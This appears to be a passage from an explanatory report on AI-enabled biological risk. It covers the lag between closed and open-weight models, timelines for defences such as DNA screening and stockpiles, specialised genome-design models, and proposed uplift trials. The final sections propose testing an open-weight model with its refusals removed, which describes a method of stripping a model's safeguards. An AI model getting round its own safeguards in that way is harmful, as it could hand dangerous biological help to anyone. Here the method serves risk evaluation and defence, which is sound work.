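The Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that Britain announced an AI Biosecurity Lab in late 2026, with £100 million from the government and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic. In the United States, the Trump administration had cut some biodefence funding and oversight by April, and important posts were empty, according to SFist.

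### What fits into a few months

If open-weight models trail closed ones in biology by the four to ten months measured for other skills, defenders will only have time to expand what they already have.

| Defence | Possible in about six months | Takes longer |
|---|---|---|
| DNA screening | Suppliers that already screen extend it to all customers | Full American policy (October 2027); most suppliers worldwide (2030 at best) |
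| Protective equipment | Buying and distributing masks from existing factories | Enough for a whole population |
| Disease monitoring | More testing at existing sites | A network that detects unfamiliar pathogens |
| Vaccines and treatments | Stockpiling products that already exist | New vaccines (about a year at the very fastest); broad-spectrum ones (no reliable date) |

Suppose that in December 2026 a closed model clearly helped novices make a virus. With a four-month lag, anyone could download a similar model in April 2027, six months before the American screening policy takes full effect. With a lag of eight to ten months, it would be available between August and October 2027, just before the policy takes full effect or at about the same time. So a few months of extra delay could be valuable for screening, because the work is already under way and has an end date, but would make almost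 no difference to a universal flu vaccine.

Much also depends on when the work starts. Governments that took Toner's warning seriously in April 2025 have had 20 months, long enough to stockpile masks and improve monitoring. Both measures also protect against natural pandemics, so governments could justify them without proof that AI was dangerous. Gronvall similarly thinks vaccines and hospital preparation deserve more money whatever the source of the next pandemic.

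### Models that were cheap from the start

Everything so far concerns general chatbots, which are expensive to train. Pilz and colleagues expect most dangerous capabilities to appear first in these models, but make an exception for specialised biological models. The computation for AlphaFold would have cost roughly $5,000 at the price per unit of computation for GPT-3's training, not counting researchers' pay and failed attempts.

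The Hindustan Times notes that a fairly small model can design new biological sequences if its developers train it on detailed genetic data. A follower with a modest budget could afford to train such a model immediately, but followers lack data and expertise. Scientists at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used the models Evo 1 and Evo 2 to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the designs worked. These viruses don't infect people, and the scientists were experts with a laboratory. But export controls on chips would not slow a similar project with a harmful aim.

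Specialised models pose a different danger from the one Toner described, because they are more useful to a trained biologist who wants something new than to a novice copying a known pathogen. Endy and others quoted by enikos.gr consider these models the larger long-term worry. The models also make screening harder, because a list of known dangerous sequences may not include one that a model has just designed. For this reason, NTI wants NIST to test screening software against AI-designed sequences. Homeland Security Newswire mentions a start-up, Radical Numerics, that claims its model can recognise engineered pathogens.

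Defenders have to act on forecasts, because others could copy a dangerous model of this kind within months or even weeks of its first demonstration. Developers could gain some time by not training the models they publish on the most sensitive data, which may work better here than limiting computation. Otherwise, protection depends on defences that work even when the pathogen isn't known in advance, such as masks and broad monitoring.

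### Evidence that would settle the dates

A larger version of Hong and colleagues' trial, using current models, would show whether the buffer has begun under the stricter standard for what counts as a demonstration. It would need roughly 320 people in each group, about four times as many as before, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success from the same low rate. Researchers could use fewer people if the main outcome were progress through the stages instead of completion. They should also give participants more practice with the models, since a determined attacker would take the time to learn. Governments and companies should agree beforehand how large an effect would count, or they will argue about the threshold after seeing the result.

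To find out whether the buffer has ended, researchers could add a third group that uses the best open-weight model, with its refusals removed. If that group clearly beat the group with only internet access, the capability would already be available to anyone. Researchers could publish the success rates and keep the conversations secret. Repeating the trial every year or so would also produce the first real measurement of the lag in biology.

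Defences need tests too. NIST could publish the share of its disguised test orders that suppliers caught, without naming the suppliers that failed. Health agencies could run unannounced exercises and record how many days it took to notice a simulated outbreak and how many more to get masks to hospitals.
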